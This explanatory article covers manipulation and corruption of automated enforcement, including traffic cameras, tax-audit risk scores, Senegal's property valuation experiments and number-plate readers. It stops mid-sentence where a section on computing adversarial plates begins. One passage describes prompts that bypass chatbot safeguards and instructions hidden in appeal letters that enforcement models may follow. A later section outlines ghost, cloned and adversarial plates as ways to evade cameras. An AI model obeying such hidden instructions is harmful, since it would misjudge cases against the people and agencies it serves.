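# Manipulation and Corruption of Automated Enforcement in Traffic, Tax and Benefits

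## What is automated enforcement, and where can it be manipulated?

Automated enforcement is the use of machines to detect a breach of a rule, select a case for investigation or impose a penalty, with or without a human check. Traffic cameras are the most familiar example. Tax authorities also use software to rank returns for audit, and welfare agencies use it to compare claims with data from banks and employers. The degree of automation varies widely. Cheng, Dong and Pang describe camera systems in *Automated Enforcement and Traffic Safety* that are mature enough to send a penalty by text message, with the driver having a right to see the evidence and contest it. In the least automated systems, a program only puts a name on a list, and an official does everything after that.

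Authorities automate traffic enforcement partly because police officers are expensive and thinly spread, so drivers expect to get away with offences. A camera can monitor one place day and night. Older cameras take a photograph when a sensor is triggered and detect only a few kinds of offence. Newer ones film continuously and use machine learning (software that derives its rules from examples) to detect many kinds. In the large southern Chinese city that Cheng and colleagues studied, accidents fell by an average of 8.3% near junctions with the newer cameras, compared with junctions that had older cameras or none. But some of the earlier studies they review found no change in injuries after cameras were installed, and one found more rear-end collisions.

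These benefits depend on the system penalising the right people, and several parties may want it to do otherwise. A police officer at the roadside has discretion, the freedom to choose among lawful responses to a case, including doing nothing. An officer can use it to show mercy or, if corrupt, to take bribes. Automation shifts much of this discretion to the people who design and configure the system, so the opportunities to manipulate decisions shift too.

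### The stages of a speeding ticket

A speeding ticket starts with a rule and a threshold, the speed at which the camera records an offence. The threshold can differ from the legal limit. Chicago's cameras ticketed drivers at 10 miles per hour over the limit until March 2021, when, as ProPublica reported, the city lowered the margin to 6. The person setting up a camera can also enter the wrong number. On 30 October 2025 a contractor replacing hardware on a Singapore expressway set three cameras to a 70 km/h limit on a road where the limit was 80. The cameras produced 1,523 wrong tickets before an audit found the mistake, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Traffic Police To Void Demerit Points And Issue Refunds For Speeding Tickets* (2026).

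The next step is measurement. In the Australian state of Victoria, fixed cameras record each car's speed with two independent units, and the case goes no further unless the readings match, according to the Victorian Government's *Speed verification*. This check guards against a faulty sensor, but it can't catch a correct reading compared against the wrong speed limit. In England, a software update left a lag of about ten seconds between some variable speed-limit signs and their cameras, so drivers who obeyed a newly raised limit triggered the camera. The Independent's *Speed camera error sees thousands of drivers wrongly fined* puts the number of false activations at about 2,650, under 0.1% of the total for the period.

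The system must then link the car to a person. A number-plate reader (also called ANPR or ALPR) uses a camera and software to turn an image of the plate into text. Cheng and colleagues cite accuracy that often exceeds 97%, but that can still leave many misread plates on a busy road. New Zealand's transport agency, NZTA, looks up the plate in the vehicle register and treats the registered person as responsible, according to its page *How we confirm a safety camera offence*. The photographs may not show who was in the car.

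The decision is mostly arithmetic. The software compares the measured speed with the threshold, and in New Zealand it also calculates the fee from the excess speed. People also review the case. New Zealand's reviewers do so before and after the register look-up. In Victoria, two officers review it independently and must agree, and the police must then be satisfied that an offence took place.

Human reviewers can check only the cases that reach them. Queensland uses image-recognition cameras to detect drivers who hold a phone or don't wear a seatbelt. In 2024 the software made 208.4 million assessments and discarded 98.7% of them, according to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025). The remaining 2.7 million went to human reviewers at the company that owns and runs the system, who passed possible offences to the state revenue office. The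 motoring site WhichCar reports only 137,000 manual reviews for the same year, and 114,000 fines. The lower review figure probably counts only the revenue office's reviews. If so, the company's staff rejected about 95% of what the software sent them. An official at the revenue office can stop a wrongful accusation, but would not normally see a case that the software or the company had dropped.

After the authority sends the penalty, the last stage is cancellation or appeal. Appeals can correct individual cases and also help reveal camera errors. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Audits on contractors’ maintenance of speed enforcement cameras and penalties for lapses* says Singapore's police check a camera's settings when appeals point to an anomaly. The ministry also says police audit every speed camera monthly, but the wrong setting on the expressway still lasted more than five weeks.

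In late 2026, police in South Australia withdrew 8,383 unpaid fines because staff had tested mobile cameras during operations rather than beforehand, as the applicable standard required. Tiền Phong's *Úc*, a Vietnamese press report, put the fines' value at about A$4.7 million. The police maintained that the cameras were accurate. They did not refund another 70,184 fines that drivers had already paid, so drivers whose cases had the same flaw were treated differently depending on how promptly they had paid.

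### The same stages in tax and benefits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, selects some returns with a statistical formula that compares them with norms for similar returns, derived from audits of a random sample. In most of the newer AI tools for tax compliance, the software gives a risk score or a recommendation and an official decides whether to pursue the case, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A risk score is a number that ranks people or firms by how likely they are to have broken a rule. The officials' choice can matter a great deal. In fiscal year 2013, according to GAO, the main process for in-person audits of small businesses and the self-employed identified about 1.6 million returns as potentially the most noncompliant, and the IRS selected about 77,500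 of them.

On 26 October 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions began a new kind of benefit check, asking banks to flag accounts that receive certain benefits and show signs of ineligibility, such as high savings. The department's *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* says that a flag does not indicate wrongdoing. Banks may automate the matching, while the department's staff decide on entitlement, according to IBTimes UK's *Can the DWP See Your Bank Statements?*.

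| Stage | US tax audit | UK check on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Rule and threshold | Tax law, plus a statistical norm for similar returns | Savings generally no higher than £16,000; limits on time abroad |
| Measurement | Figures on the return, later the taxpayer's records | Account balances and dates of transactions abroad |
| Identification | The filer, sometimes business partners or investors too | Holders of the account that receives the benefit, and of linked or joint accounts |
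| Decision | A formula or model ranks the return | The bank flags an account that matches an indicator |
| Human check | An official opens an audit; an examiner asks for documents | Staff review the claim and may question the claimant |
| Penalty | A proposed change to the tax owed | A lower payment, or none, and recovery of any overpayment |
| Cancellation or appeal | A conference with a manager, mediation, an appeal or court | Reconsideration by the department, then a tribunal |

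A speed camera measures the conduct the law forbids, while tax and benefit checks usually begin with what people report about themselves. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *DWP’s Eligibility Verification powers* (2025), British officials could already compare a claimant's earnings with tax data but relied on the claimant's word for savings and time abroad.

### Who can manipulate a stage

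The person being checked can change the input. Spoofing means feeding a system a false input, such as another car's number plate or a forged bank statement. An adversarial example is an input altered, often slightly, so that a machine-learning model misreads it but a person usually does not. Gaming means changing what a system measures to get a better decision than one's true situation warrants. For example, if a formula flags unusual tax returns, a taxpayer can game it by inflating deductions only to the norm for similar returns.

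An insider is an official, technician or contractor with access to the system's data, settings or case assignment. Insiders can stop a case even when the offence was recorded accurately. In September 2026 Greek police arrested an officer in Volos who handled traffic tickets that other authorities had sent to his station for delivery to drivers. He is accused of taking €250 to €700 to hold back a ticket so that it never reached the tax office or the municipality, as autotypos.gr's *Βόλος* reported.

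Corruption of this kind takes two forms, collusion and extortion. In collusion, the official and the rule-breaker both gain at the public's expense. In 2026 a South African court convicted a traffic officer who had offered to make a matter "go away" for R200 when the prescribed fine was R1,125, according to The Citizen's *Burgers and cash bribes*. Had the driver's employer agreed, the driver or employer would have saved R925 and the public would have lost the whole fine. In extortion, an official demands payment from someone who owes nothing or less than the amount demanded. One of the Volos drivers paid €350, half of a €700 demand, believing it was a lawful charge for the return of his plates, according to the police statement in topontiki.gr's *Βόλος* (2026). If he owed no such charge, this was extortion, though another driver who paid the same officer to lose a ticket would have been colluding.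 Victims of extortion have a reason to complain, as this driver did, but people who benefit from collusion have every reason to keep quiet, so the known cases are a poor guide to how common collusion is.

The operator, the agency or company that runs the system and may gain from its penalties, can alter a technical setting that few drivers would notice. In 2014 Chicago began to accept red-light tickets where the yellow light had lasted 2.9 seconds, a tenth of a second below the earlier minimum. ABA Journal's *Chicago generated 77,000 additional red-light tickets by shortening yellow-light times, report says* relays the city inspector general's finding that the unannounced change produced 77,000 additional tickets. At $100 each, they come to $7.7 million. The change came while the city was replacing its camera vendor during a corruption investigation, though the timing alone does not prove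 that anyone made it for the money.

The authority that sets the rule can go further, because it can openly and lawfully redefine the offence. Chicago, for example, cut its speeding margin from 10 to 6 miles per hour over the limit. Its cameras issued 2,667,788 tickets in 2021, up 273% on the year before, according to Tucker's *UIC Study Shows Little Relationship Between Chicago Speed Cameras' Safety Impact*. ProPublica gave a projection that the new $35 tickets would raise $40 million to $45 million in a year. The mayor said the purpose was safety. Researchers at the University of Illinois at Chicago found little relationship between the number of tickets cameras issued and the cameras' effect on safety. This weakens the mayor's defence but does not show that revenue was the real motive.

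### Robustness and corruption resistance

An automated enforcement system is robust if it makes correct decisions despite hostile inputs, such as a spoofed license plate, and corruption-resistant if it does so even when the people in charge of it are self-interested.

Suppose a camera has two matching speed sensors and a plate reader that altered plates can't fool, so drivers would struggle to deceive it. If someone with access sets its limit to 70 km/h on an 80 km/h road, an innocent driver travelling at 76 can still be fined, even though the speed and plate readings are correct. The Singapore contractor made this change by accident, and a contractor who profited from tickets could make it on purpose. Reviewers may catch the error if they check that the limit in the camera's data is correct, as New Zealand's procedure requires, but a reviewer who only compared the speed with that limit would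 see a valid offence.

Drivers can also manipulate a system that gives officials nothing to sell. A camera could have published settings that nobody can secretly change, send every ticket straight to the registered owner, and give no employee the power to delete one. A driver with a copied plate could still send all his fines to a stranger. The stranger would then need someone with the power to cancel them, which is what the Volos officer allegedly offered for sale.

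### What different software allows people to inspect and attack

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government software by what officials and citizens can do with it, including whether anyone can read its reasoning. Hand-coded systems are the easiest to read, because programmers wrote the rules. Florida, Texas and California have run benefit eligibility on such systems, and their failures typically came from rules that programmers had coded wrongly or from software that distorted policy. Even in readable code, thousands of rules may interact in ways nobody can follow, and the effect of a plain rule can be easy to miss. For example, a rule that refuses benefits after six months out of work could penalise women on maternity leave. Outsiders can learn a fixed rule and stay just within it. An insider can change the rule,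 though an auditor can find the change by comparing two versions of the code.

Learned risk scores take their rules from past cases. Some use models that auditors can inspect directly. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, for example, scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, using a statistical model whose weights auditors can examine one by one. Other learned models, including the deep neural networks that recognise images, are hard even for experts to inspect, so auditors have to test them with cases and check the outputs. These networks are particularly vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err. Insiders can also manipulate a learned score by choosing or editing the past cases it learns from, a method that doesn't work on hand-coded rules.

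An agency can keep even an easily understood model secret. Britain is testing a machine-learning model that picks Universal Credit claims for review, and officials keep some of its criteria confidential to protect the benefit system, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. This makes the model harder to game, but it also makes a distorted criterion harder for claimants and outside researchers to spot. GAO counted 126 active uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, and the IRS could leave 65 of them off its public list because they were sensitive or were exempt research.

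Language models, the software behind chatbots, are even harder to examine. Outside companies usually train them on text that the agency cannot fully inspect. A model can generate a fluent explanation of its answer, but Rystrøm and colleagues warn that the explanation may not reflect how the model produced the answer. Agencies therefore have to rely mainly on testing, and they can test too little. For example, New York City's chatbot for business owners wrongly suggested that employers could take some of their workers' tips.

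Attackers can manipulate a language model with ordinary words. The Queensland Audit Office noted that experts have used specially written prompts to bypass the safeguards of chatbots of the kind the state gives its employees. In enforcement, a model that reads appeal letters, receipts and other documents for evidence may also follow instructions hidden in them, whereas text in a letter cannot alter a hand-coded comparison between 76 and 80. Language models also make manipulation easier for insiders, because their standing instructions are in plain language and changing them takes no programming. Agentic systems, which use such models to search databases and take a series of actions on their own, create further opportunities for manipulation. These systems may already have acted on a false document by the time an auditor reads the final output, so Rystrøm and colleagues call for people to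 monitor them while they run and be able to intervene.

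## Does automation reduce bribery and favouritism?

Suppose a police officer stops a speeding driver who owes a fine of 100. The officer can write the ticket or take a bribe to forget it. If he takes the bribe, there is a 1% chance that his superiors find out and he loses a job worth 2,000 to him. That is an expected loss of 20, so he will want more than 20. The driver will pay anything below 100, so any bribe between 20 and 100 suits both of them. If they split the gain evenly, the bribe is 60 and each is 40 better off, after allowing for the officer's risk.

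Heavier fines don't end this bargain. If the fine doubles to 200 and nothing else changes, the range widens to between 20 and 200, and an even split gives a bribe of 110. Speeding now costs the driver more, but the officer collects the money. The bargain ends only when the officer's expected sanction exceeds the fine. With a fine of 100 and a job worth 2,000, his superiors would have to catch more than one bribe in twenty. The South African officer who asked for less than a fifth of the fine presumably thought his risk was small.

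Cheaper appeals can prevent extortion, but they do nothing about collusion, because neither party would appeal. If an officer threatens an innocent driver with a false ticket, the driver may be sure to win an appeal but lose 30 in travel and missed work. He will then pay up to 30 to avoid appealing, and an officer with an expected sanction of 20 can still make a profit. If an appeal cost the driver only 10, the two could not agree on a bribe.

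Favouritism works in much the same way. An officer who lets off a cousin or a colleague gets gratitude or a later favour instead of money, so he runs less risk.

### What a camera removes, and what it leaves for sale

When an officer stops a driver at the roadside, the driver can pay a bribe before any record of the offence exists. A camera records the offence first, and the driver learns of it later from a letter or text message, with no officer present to bribe. To escape the fine, the driver has to find someone who can alter or delete the record, and a deletion can leave a trace that a roadside bribe does not. Extortion also becomes harder, because an official who wants to threaten an innocent driver needs a false record.

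But an insider who can delete records has far more to sell than the officer had. If each bribe carries a 1% risk of detection, an officer who charges 60 will take an average of about 100 bribes, worth about 6,000, before his superiors catch him. An insider who can cancel 1,000 tickets of 100 each, and charges 50 per ticket, takes 50,000. Even if his employer is certain to find out and dismiss him from a job worth the same 2,000, he gains 48,000.

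The insider would struggle to find 1,000 buyers who will keep quiet. If each had a 0.5% chance of reporting him, the chance that at least one would is above 99%. He would be safer selling to a haulage company with many fines, or to a fixer who collected the drivers' money and was the only one to deal with him. He also risks more than his job if a court can imprison him or confiscate what he took.

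A camera should therefore cut petty bribery at the roadside, but it may replace some of it with fewer, larger corrupt deals. How much corruption remains can't be calculated by arithmetic, because it depends on who can cancel a ticket and how closely anyone watches them. Three field experiments, all on taxes, give some evidence of what happens when software takes over part of an official's job.

### Electronic tax filing in Tajikistan

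Okunogbe and Pouliquen (2022), in *Technology, Taxation, and Corruption*, studied what happened when firms in Dushanbe, Tajikistan, began filing their tax declarations online instead of handing them to an official. Under the paper system, each firm dealt with one assigned official, who had to sign the declaration before the tax authority accepted it. He could refuse to sign until the firm declared more, which would help him meet the monthly revenue target the authority set for his assigned firms. He could also help the firm declare less, and it might pay him for the lower bill. In a World Bank survey from before the study, 32% of firms expected to give gifts in meetings with tax officials.

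The official's power was narrow. Other officials carried out the audits, and firms paid their tax at a bank or by electronic transfer, so he never handled the money. He could take bribes only for his signature, which electronic filing made unnecessary.

Firms that choose to file online probably differ from those that don't, so simply comparing the two groups would mislead. Okunogbe and Pouliquen randomised how much help each firm got. All 1,498 firms attended a general training session on tax. One group of 594 also saw a demonstration of electronic filing, and a representative of the company running the programme then completed their registration unless they opted out. A second group of 296 saw the demonstration but had to register themselves, and the remaining 608 got only the general session. About a year later, 93% of the first group had filed electronically at least once, against 63%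 of the second and 59% of the third. Completing the registration for firms greatly increased electronic filing, while the demonstration alone made almost no difference.

The main estimates come from comparing the first group with the other two and attributing any difference to the extra third or so of firms that switched because of the help. They therefore apply to firms that needed the help to switch. Firms that would have registered without it are on both sides of the comparison, so they cancel out.

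Few firms will admit to bribery, so the survey used a list experiment. Half the firms saw a list of four lawful ways to deal with tax problems, such as going to court, and said how many they had used. The other half saw the same list with "made unofficial payments" added. No firm had to say which ones it had used. The difference between the two groups' average answers estimates the share of firms that paid bribes.

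Electronic filing saved the firms that switched 4.7 hours a month, about 40% of the time firms typically spent on tax. It had no statistically significant average effect on tax payments or bribes. An estimated 7.5% of firms in the comparison groups paid bribes, against 2% in the group that got help, but this gap could easily be due to chance. The results are consistent with a useful fall in bribery, no change, or a rise of up to 7 percentage points.

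Electronic filing seems to have had opposite effects on two groups of firms, a difference that is lost in the averages. Okunogbe and Pouliquen divided the firms by the tax authority's own risk score, taking a high score as a sign that a firm was probably evading tax before electronic filing. Among firms above the median score, electronic filing raised tax payments by 25,737 somoni ($3,680) a year, roughly doubling them. Among firms below the median, it lowered payments by an estimated 40%, but that estimate is not statistically significant and only some of the other measures of tax paid support it.

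The paper attributes the result for high-risk firms to collusion. Officials had been helping these firms pay less, and stopped when the meetings ended. The paper offers two explanations for the low-risk firms but can't determine which is right. Officials may have known enough about these firms to make them pay what they owed, in which case electronic filing let them evade more. Or officials may have been overcharging them to meet revenue targets. Several firms complained of this in interviews, and one said that officials usually wanted it to declare about twice its real turnover. Collusion can also lead to overcharging, because an official who has sold low tax bills to some firms must make up the missing revenue from others.

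The evidence on bribes is weaker than the evidence on tax. Low-risk firms paid fewer bribes after switching to electronic filing, which fits the idea that officials had been extorting money from them. But the list experiment put the share of bribe-payers among low-risk firms that got help at minus 4%. This impossible value reflects the noise in the method, which estimates the share as the difference between two small-sample averages. The direction of the effect is believable, but its size is unreliable. Among high-risk firms, where collusion was supposedly worst, the survey found no significant fall in bribes, so the case that electronic filing broke up collusion rests on the tax these firms paid.

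The effect of electronic filing did not last. Firms that stood to lose from it were slower to adopt it and quicker to abandon it. In the groups that got no help with registration, firms with a risk score one standard deviation higher were about 7 percentage points less likely to switch. In the group that did get help, 22% of high-risk firms had stopped filing electronically within six months, compared with 9% of low-risk firms, and the gain in tax faded as they returned to paper. Even firms that kept filing online had to visit the tax office every quarter to confirm that their payments were up to date.

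A firm that gains from colluding with an official will keep dealing with that official in person for as long as the law allows. Traffic enforcement has less of this problem because a speeding driver can't choose to have an officer measure his speed instead of a camera. The problem may return on appeal if the driver can choose which office or clerk hears his case.

Other evidence links face-to-face dealings with bribery. Okunogbe and Pouliquen cite a study by Sequeira and Djankov that found significantly more customs corruption in the port of Maputo, where clearing agents submitted their documents in person, than in Durban, where customs processed them online. The ports are in different countries and differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

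### A risk score against tax inspectors in Senegal

Besides replacing meetings with electronic filing, automation can take decisions away from officials. In Senegal, researchers working with the tax administration tried this with the choice of which firms to audit. Until 2018, inspectors chose all the firms themselves, using a few rules of thumb such as skipping those recently audited. An inspector with that discretion can take a bribe to keep a firm off the list, or audit a firm's rival as a favour.

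*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which inspectors selected half of the annual audit programme and a risk score selected the other half. Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits the score selected. Those audits detected 47% less evasion, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

The 47% is a revised figure. The abstract that Bachas and colleagues published with the Centre for Economic Policy Research in September 2025 gave the shortfall in detected evasion as 89% and the gap in completed audits as 18 points. The lower figures appear in the World Bank's current abstract and in the record of data and code that Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026) published as *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*. The inspectors do better in both versions, but by much less in the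 current one. In a World Bank review also headed *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) reran the code and reproduced every table and figure in the body of the paper. Their check confirms that the results follow from the data and the code, but not that the data are good.

The score was simple, and its design helps to explain why it lost. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues' *How to target enforcement at scale?* (2022), an early draft, describes how they built it. They merged each firm's tax declarations with customs records, payments from the state and, in later years, reports from its trading partners. They then looked for two kinds of irregularity. A discrepancy is a conflict between sources, such as a firm declaring less turnover than its imports imply. An anomaly is a figure that is unusual compared with similar firms, such as a very low profit margin. Firms received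 more points for bigger irregularities. The researchers weighted these indicators, added them up and combined the results for four years into a single score, with slightly more weight on recent years.

They set the weights by judgement. They gave discrepancies more weight than low margins, because a low margin may only mean that a business is doing badly. They chose this approach over a machine-learning model trained on past audits because few audit results existed in digital form and they wanted a formula that inspectors could understand. One such model, which they tried early on, predicted past evasion about as well as the simple indicators. According to the later paper, machine learning would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

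Inspectors could also work around the score. Their spreadsheets marked the cases they had not chosen themselves as coming from "new methods". The researchers listed each inspector's cases in random order, and the head of the tax administration urged staff to follow that order, but nobody could enforce this, and inspectors' pay and career prospects did not depend on it. The 17-point drop in completed audits shows that inspectors did not complete many of the cases the score selected.

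This makes the 47% hard to interpret. The study counts evasion only if an inspector finds it. An inspector who picks a firm because he knows something about it will also know where to look, and he may put more effort into proving his own hunch than into a case a computer selected. The shortfall probably reflects both poor targets and half-hearted audits. The distinction matters a good deal for judging whether the inspectors were better at spotting evaders, but it may not matter to an authority deciding whether to buy such a score, because its own inspectors would also be doing the audits.

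The inspectors' success at finding evasion also does not show that they were honest. A firm with a large hidden tax bill is the best target for both an honest inspector and a corrupt one, because the size of the bill limits how large a bribe the firm would pay.

The score left inspectors free to decide how much to find, which may explain why it failed to reduce corruption. A firm on the audit list could still pay its inspector to find little. The score made it harder for inspectors to sell a place off the list, but that was the less valuable favour, and they could still provide it because many of the selected cases were never audited. This explanation is inferred from the design, but it fits the result. A clerk who receives tickets from a traffic camera is in a similar position, because he may be able to quietly lose them.

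### Valuing property in Dakar

The second Senegalese experiment had the opposite result. Senegal taxes property on its yearly rental value, which tax officials had been estimating by inspecting buildings and talking to the occupants. They had hardly any reliable price data, because most tenancies in Dakar are informal and owners rarely report sales. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, tested software against these officials during the country's first digital property census. They randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods, with more than 41,600 properties, into two equal groups.

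In 47 neighbourhoods the officials set the values themselves. They asked about rents where they could, and otherwise used their own judgement. In the other 47 they recorded eighteen features visible from the street, such as the type of cladding and whether the building had a balcony. A formula combined these with the location and the built area measured from satellite images. The officials never saw the resulting values. Afterwards the researchers applied a second formula, which left out the eighteen features, to the same 47 neighbourhoods.

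Both formulas have the same basic form:

ln(yearly rental value) = constant + b × ln(built area) + c × number of floors + neighbourhood effect

Built area here means the building's ground area multiplied by its number of floors. The neighbourhood effect is a fixed amount added or subtracted for each small district. The first formula also adds an amount for each of the eighteen features. Because this formula predicts the logarithm of the value, each feature changes the estimate by a percentage rather than a fixed sum.

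Knebelmann and colleagues needed ground truth, meaning the facts of a case established independently of the system under test, to set the numbers in the formulas and to judge the results. They hired licensed property assessors, who valued 4,916 properties. The assessors' daily fee was ten times that of the field officials, so the government could not afford to send them everywhere. The comparison covers the 2,289 properties with both an assessor's valuation and the other data the study required.

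The officials' valuations differed from the assessors' by roughly 8.5 million CFA francs on average, more than the median property value of 5.6 million. The formula that used the officials' observations cut the average error by 45%, while the formula without those observations cut it by 56%.

When the assessors supplied the eighteen features, the first formula explained 90% of the variation in values, against 86% for the simpler one. But the field officials made mistakes in recording the features, especially the type of cladding, which takes some expertise to identify. These mistakes outweighed the benefit of the extra information, so the simpler formula won. It still used one fact gathered on the ground, the number of floors, which came from the assessors. Better satellite images could supply it, and the main results hold when the researchers leave out building height.

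The formulas were calibrated on the assessors' valuations and then tested against them, which could have favoured the formulas over the officials. Knebelmann and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on properties kept out of the calibration, with almost the same result. They also built formulas from values that owners and tenants had given in surveys. These were much less accurate but still beat the officials, although the advantage was statistically significant only for the median error. The assessors' reliability is harder to test because only one assessor saw each property, but their values correlate fairly well, at 0.74, with the rents that the census recorded for fully rented buildings.

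#### Ignorance or bribery?

The officials' errors looked like corruption. They valued cheap properties almost correctly and expensive ones at a small fraction of their worth. For the most expensive fifth of properties, the law implied a tax of 8.6% of rental value, but the officials' valuations produced a median tax of 1.7%. This pattern fits bribery because rich owners gain the most from a low valuation and can best afford to bribe an official for one.

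Knebelmann and colleagues concluded that the officials just didn't know what expensive houses were worth. The researchers showed 166 officials photographs of two properties, one cheap and one expensive, and asked for the monthly rent of each. No owner was involved and nobody could gain from a low answer. The officials still put the expensive property at 31% of its market value on average. In the field, their median valuation for the top fifth of properties had been 23% of market value, so most of the error appeared even with no chance of a bribe.

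They also compared visits where the official had met the owner with those where he hadn't. Bribery would presumably require a meeting, so it should lead to lower valuations when the two had met. In the top fifth, officials who had met the owner valued the property at 31% of its worth, and those who had not valued it at 20%. This difference is in the opposite direction and is not statistically significant. In a survey of owners, 1% said that anyone had asked them for a bribe at any point in the tax process.

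The photograph test is the most persuasive of these because it reproduces the pattern of undervaluation without a corrupt motive. It shows that ignorance is enough to explain the undervaluation, though it doesn't rule out that a few officials also took money. The officials had less to offer in return for a bribe than a traffic officer does. They only set the value, while a separate administration sent out the bills and collected the payments, so an owner who bribed them would have been buying a lower bill that arrived much later from someone else.

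The experiment provides more evidence on favouritism. In the photograph test, the researchers told a random half of the officials that the owner was retired and the other half that the owner was employed. Officials valued the "retired" owner's property about 31% lower, although the picture was the same. Retirement suggests vulnerability in Senegal, and 42% of the officials disagreed that it was fair for a retired owner to pay the tax at all. The lower values did not match need very well, since retired owners in the surveys were no poorer than others, though some people would still call them merciful. They also made an owner's bill depend on the sympathies of the official who visited. Differences between individual officials explained 34% of the variation in valuation errors when officials set the values, and 9% when they only recorded features for the formula.

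Automated valuation set the tax too high for the cheapest fifth of properties. Their tax should have come to 4.4% of rental value. The officials' valuations gave 3.8%, the formula that used the officials' observations gave 6.7%, and the simpler formula without them gave 5.4%. Formulas of this kind tend to value unusual properties too close to the average, and a shabby interior doesn't show up in a satellite image. Officials valued cheap properties more accurately when they met the owner or visited a rented property. If the government's main worry is overcharging the poorest owners, Knebelmann and colleagues suggest leaving the cheapest fifth to officials and using the simpler formula for the rest.

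Compared with the officials' valuations, the simpler formula raised the total amount billed by 68% but total payments by only 15%. Appeals, complaints and visits to the tax office remained rare. They were slightly more common where a formula had set the value, but the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for the size of the bill.

### Why the two Senegalese results differ

Inspectors did better than the software at choosing audits, while field officials did worse than it at valuing houses. The two experiments involved different tasks but the same national tax administration, and one researcher, Bassirou Sarr, worked on both. So neither the country nor the institution explains the difference in results.

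| | Choosing firms to audit | Valuing property |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find firms that are hiding something | Estimate the value of a building anyone can see |
| Data | Tax declarations; outside records for about 28% of taxpayers | Location and built area for nearly every property |
| Ground truth | Known only for firms that inspectors had audited, with few digital records | Assessors' valuations of 4,916 properties |
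| Officials | Career inspectors, many specialised by sector or area | 268 temporary staff with four days' training |
| Officials' power over the result | Could leave a case undone or audit it half-heartedly | Could only enter wrong features, or nothing at all in the simpler formula |
| Which found more evasion, or valued more accurately | Inspectors | Both formulas |

A firm that evades tax tries to make its declarations look normal, and the risk score was based mostly on those declarations. A property's value is harder to hide, because in Dakar it depends mostly on size and neighbourhood, which are both visible from above. An inspector may also have heard that a firm's warehouse is busier than its accounts suggest, while a temporary worker visiting an expensive district for the first time has no comparable knowledge.

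Good ground-truth data probably matters as much as any of this. The property formulas were estimated from thousands of valuations spread across the city. The audit researchers had no such sample, so they fell back on judgement and international practice. Old audit records would have helped less than might be expected from their number, because they reveal evasion only among firms that inspectors had already chosen to audit, and a model trained on them would learn little about firms that nobody suspected.

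A tax authority can solve this problem by auditing some taxpayers at random, as the IRS does for its statistical formula. Pakistan did this on a larger scale, assigning audits completely at random in some years. In *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, Lacoste and Farooq (2025) trained several models on income tax returns from those years, then compared the models' selections with official policy in other years. Random audits are expensive because many of the people audited are honest, but without them an authority can't tell whether its software or inspectors are missing the worst offenders.

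The officials' skill is the hardest of these factors to isolate, because the two experiments differed in so many other ways. The property study does give some indication of how much the gap would have narrowed with better staff. Knebelmann and colleagues ranked the field officials by accuracy and removed them one at a time, starting with the least accurate. They had to drop 77 officials, or 39%, before the rest were no longer significantly worse than the weaker of the two formulas, which used officials' observations. Officials with at least three years of higher education were more likely to be among the more accurate, but choosing staff on that basis would have improved the valuations only slightly.

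Measuring a car's speed is much closer to valuing a house than to choosing a firm to audit. Speed is observable, a second instrument can check it, and the driver can't misreport it. Software should therefore detect speeding better than an officer does, and it removes the officer's chance to take a bribe on the spot for letting the driver go. Deciding whether to cancel a ticket is more like an audit, because it depends on the driver's account, which may be false, and on whether and how thoroughly an official investigates it.

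## How are traffic cameras and number-plate readers deceived?

A traffic camera identifies a car only by its number plate, whereas a police officer who stops the car can ask the driver who he is. So even when the camera measures the speed correctly, the fine can go to the wrong person, or to nobody. This is why people who want to escape cameras mostly interfere with the plate rather than the speed measurement.

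### How a plate reader works

The camera first photographs the car, often in infrared light, which a normal plate reflects strongly towards the lens. A detection model then outputs a box around the area of the photograph most likely to be a plate, along with a confidence score. If the score is too low, the system proceeds as if there were no plate.

Character-recognition software turns the contents of the box into text. Older readers cut the image into single characters and classify them one by one, while newer ones use a neural network to read the whole sequence at once (Zha, Meng and colleagues, *RoLMA*). Finally, the system looks up the text in the vehicle register or compares it with a list, such as one of cars that have paid a toll.

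Checking plate readings against the vehicle register catches some mistakes, because many incorrect readings match no car, but it misses any that match somebody else's number.

### Unreadable, copied and misread plates

A ghost plate shows the car's true number, but cameras can't read it. This is possible because a plate can look very different in infrared than in visible light, as laboratory and field research for the police found (Gurney, Rhead and colleagues, *The Effect of Retro-reflectivity and Reflectance of UK Number Plates*). No innocent driver is billed, but the public loses the fine or toll and the police lose track of the car. The loss is also hard to notice, because a ghost plate produces the same failed read as dirt or poor light and so raises no alert, as a company that sells detection equipment points out in Highways News' *Closing the ANPR gap even further*.

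A cloned plate is a copy of another car's plate. The camera reads it correctly, but the penalty goes to the other car's owner. In June 2026 Sandra Yarwood, a Londoner, came home from a five-day holiday to two penalty notices. She eventually received 32 from seven councils, totalling about £2,500, according to LBC's *Bogus 'ghost' number plates face fresh crackdown*. She had to contest each one separately, which she estimated took about 32 hours. Another victim needed about a year to clear his fines, according to Which?'s *The big ANPR glitch and why license plate cameras get it wrong*.

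The last method is to turn the plate or its surroundings into an adversarial example, so that the software outputs a wrong number. In an untargeted attack, any wrong number will do, and the result often belongs to nobody. In a targeted attack, the driver chooses the number, and its owner gets the penalty. That owner can contest the penalty more easily than the victim of a cloned plate, because the photograph shows a different number from his.

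| | Ghost plate | Cloned plate | Adversarial plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer at the roadside reads | The true number | Another car's number | The true number |
| Camera system outputs | Nothing, or a fragment | Another car's number | A wrong number |
| Who bears the cost | The public | The owner of the copied plate | The owner of the wrong number, or the public if it has none |
| What a person checking the photograph can do | Notice the failed read, but perhaps not identify the car | Compare the car with the register entry | Read the plate and correct the text |

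### How an attacker computes an adversarial plate

An attacker who has a copy of the reader can treat the attack as an optimisation problem. In general form, the attacker looks for the alteration d that minimises

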